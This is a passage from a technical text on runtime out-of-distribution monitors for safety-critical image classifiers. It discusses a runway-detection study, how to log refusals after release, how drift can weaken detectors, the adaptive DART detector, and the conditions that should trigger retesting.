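Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, provide evidence for the last point. They added three monitors to a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One compares the aircraft's position and angle with the operational design domain. Another compares the brightness, saturation and two other properties of the image with those of the training images. The third compares the network's internal features with those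 from its correct training answers. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images. The shares below follow from the published results:

| Monitor | All images refused | Errors caught | Correct answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight conditions | 20.5% | 22.8% | 19.9% |
| Image appearance | 19.1% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 19.8% | 8.3% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48.0% | 39.0% |

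Refusing images at random would catch a share of errors equal to the share of images refused. On this test, the first two monitors barely beat that baseline, while the monitor of internal features caught about twice as many errors as random refusal would. The monitors caught largely different errors, as Dario and colleagues stress, but so would monitors that refused images at random. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the monitors reject too many correct answers for safety-critical use.

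Corrupting the images reversed the ranking. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The monitor of internal features caught about 6% of those errors, while the appearance monitor caught all of them by refusing every image. Under the mildest noise, the appearance monitor still refused almost every image, although the network was right on 68% of them. All these images show a runway, so the test covers covariate shift, not unknown classes.

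A supplier has good reason to run both kinds of monitor and to test each against its own purpose. If the system refuses an input whenever either monitor flags it, their false refusals can add up, so the limit in the requirement must apply to the combined total. The system should also record which monitor triggered the refusal, because a dark image calls for another reading, while an unknown object calls for a fallback or human review.

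### Monitoring after release

For each refusal, the log that the safety case relies on should record the input, its score, the threshold, the software version, the response and a person's eventual verdict. This log leaves out any out-of-distribution inputs that the system accepted, so the operator also has to sample accepted inputs.

Randomly sampling accepted inputs is an inefficient way to find the OOD inputs that the detector missed. With a 74% miss rate, about one accepted input in 1,280 is OOD, and a random sample of 1,000 has a 46% chance of containing none. Checking the accepted inputs with the lowest scores finds more OOD inputs, but it misses those with high scores, which are the most worrying. Reviewers can find some of these through incident reports, complaints and disagreements with another sensor.

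A daily refusal rate is easy to compute and sensitive to changes in valid inputs. In the example, the number of refusals would vary by chance by about 220 from day to day if the inputs were independent. A dirty lens that raised false refusals from 5% to 6% would add almost 10,000 refusals. But if the number of OOD inputs doubled to 2,000, a detector with a 74% miss rate would produce only about 210 more refusals, which is within ordinary variation. A steady refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that the surroundings have stayed the same, and the higher the detector's miss rate, the weaker the evidence.

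Drift can also make the scores themselves unreliable. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to both known and unknown images. Several detectors that rely on stored training statistics fell to about chance level, which makes a threshold chosen on uncorrupted images useless.

The DART detector adapts while it runs. It keeps one average of the features for inputs that seem known and another for inputs that seem unknown, and updates both with every batch. On corrupted ImageNet images, its AUROC was at least 9 points higher than that of earlier methods. In the main tests, however, half of each batch was OOD. If only one input in a thousand were OOD, a batch of 200 would contain none 82% of the time, but DART would still divide it into two groups. A detector that changes in use also differs from the one testers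 approved, so a supplier would have to limit how far it can change and test it at those limits.

The supplier should write down the conditions for a new test before release, with numbers where possible:

- The supplier changes the classifier, the detector, the threshold, the camera or the image processing.
- The list of classes or the operational design domain changes.
- The refusal rate leaves a stated range for more than a stated number of days.
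- Reviewers find more OOD inputs of some kind than the hazard budget assumed.
- Someone confirms a miss of a kind that the tests did not include.
- Reviewers catch fewer of the known OOD images in their queue than the safety case requires.

The system may still be in use during a new test, so the plan also has to state what happens in the meantime. For example, it could state that the speed-limit reader relies on its map until the detector has passed.
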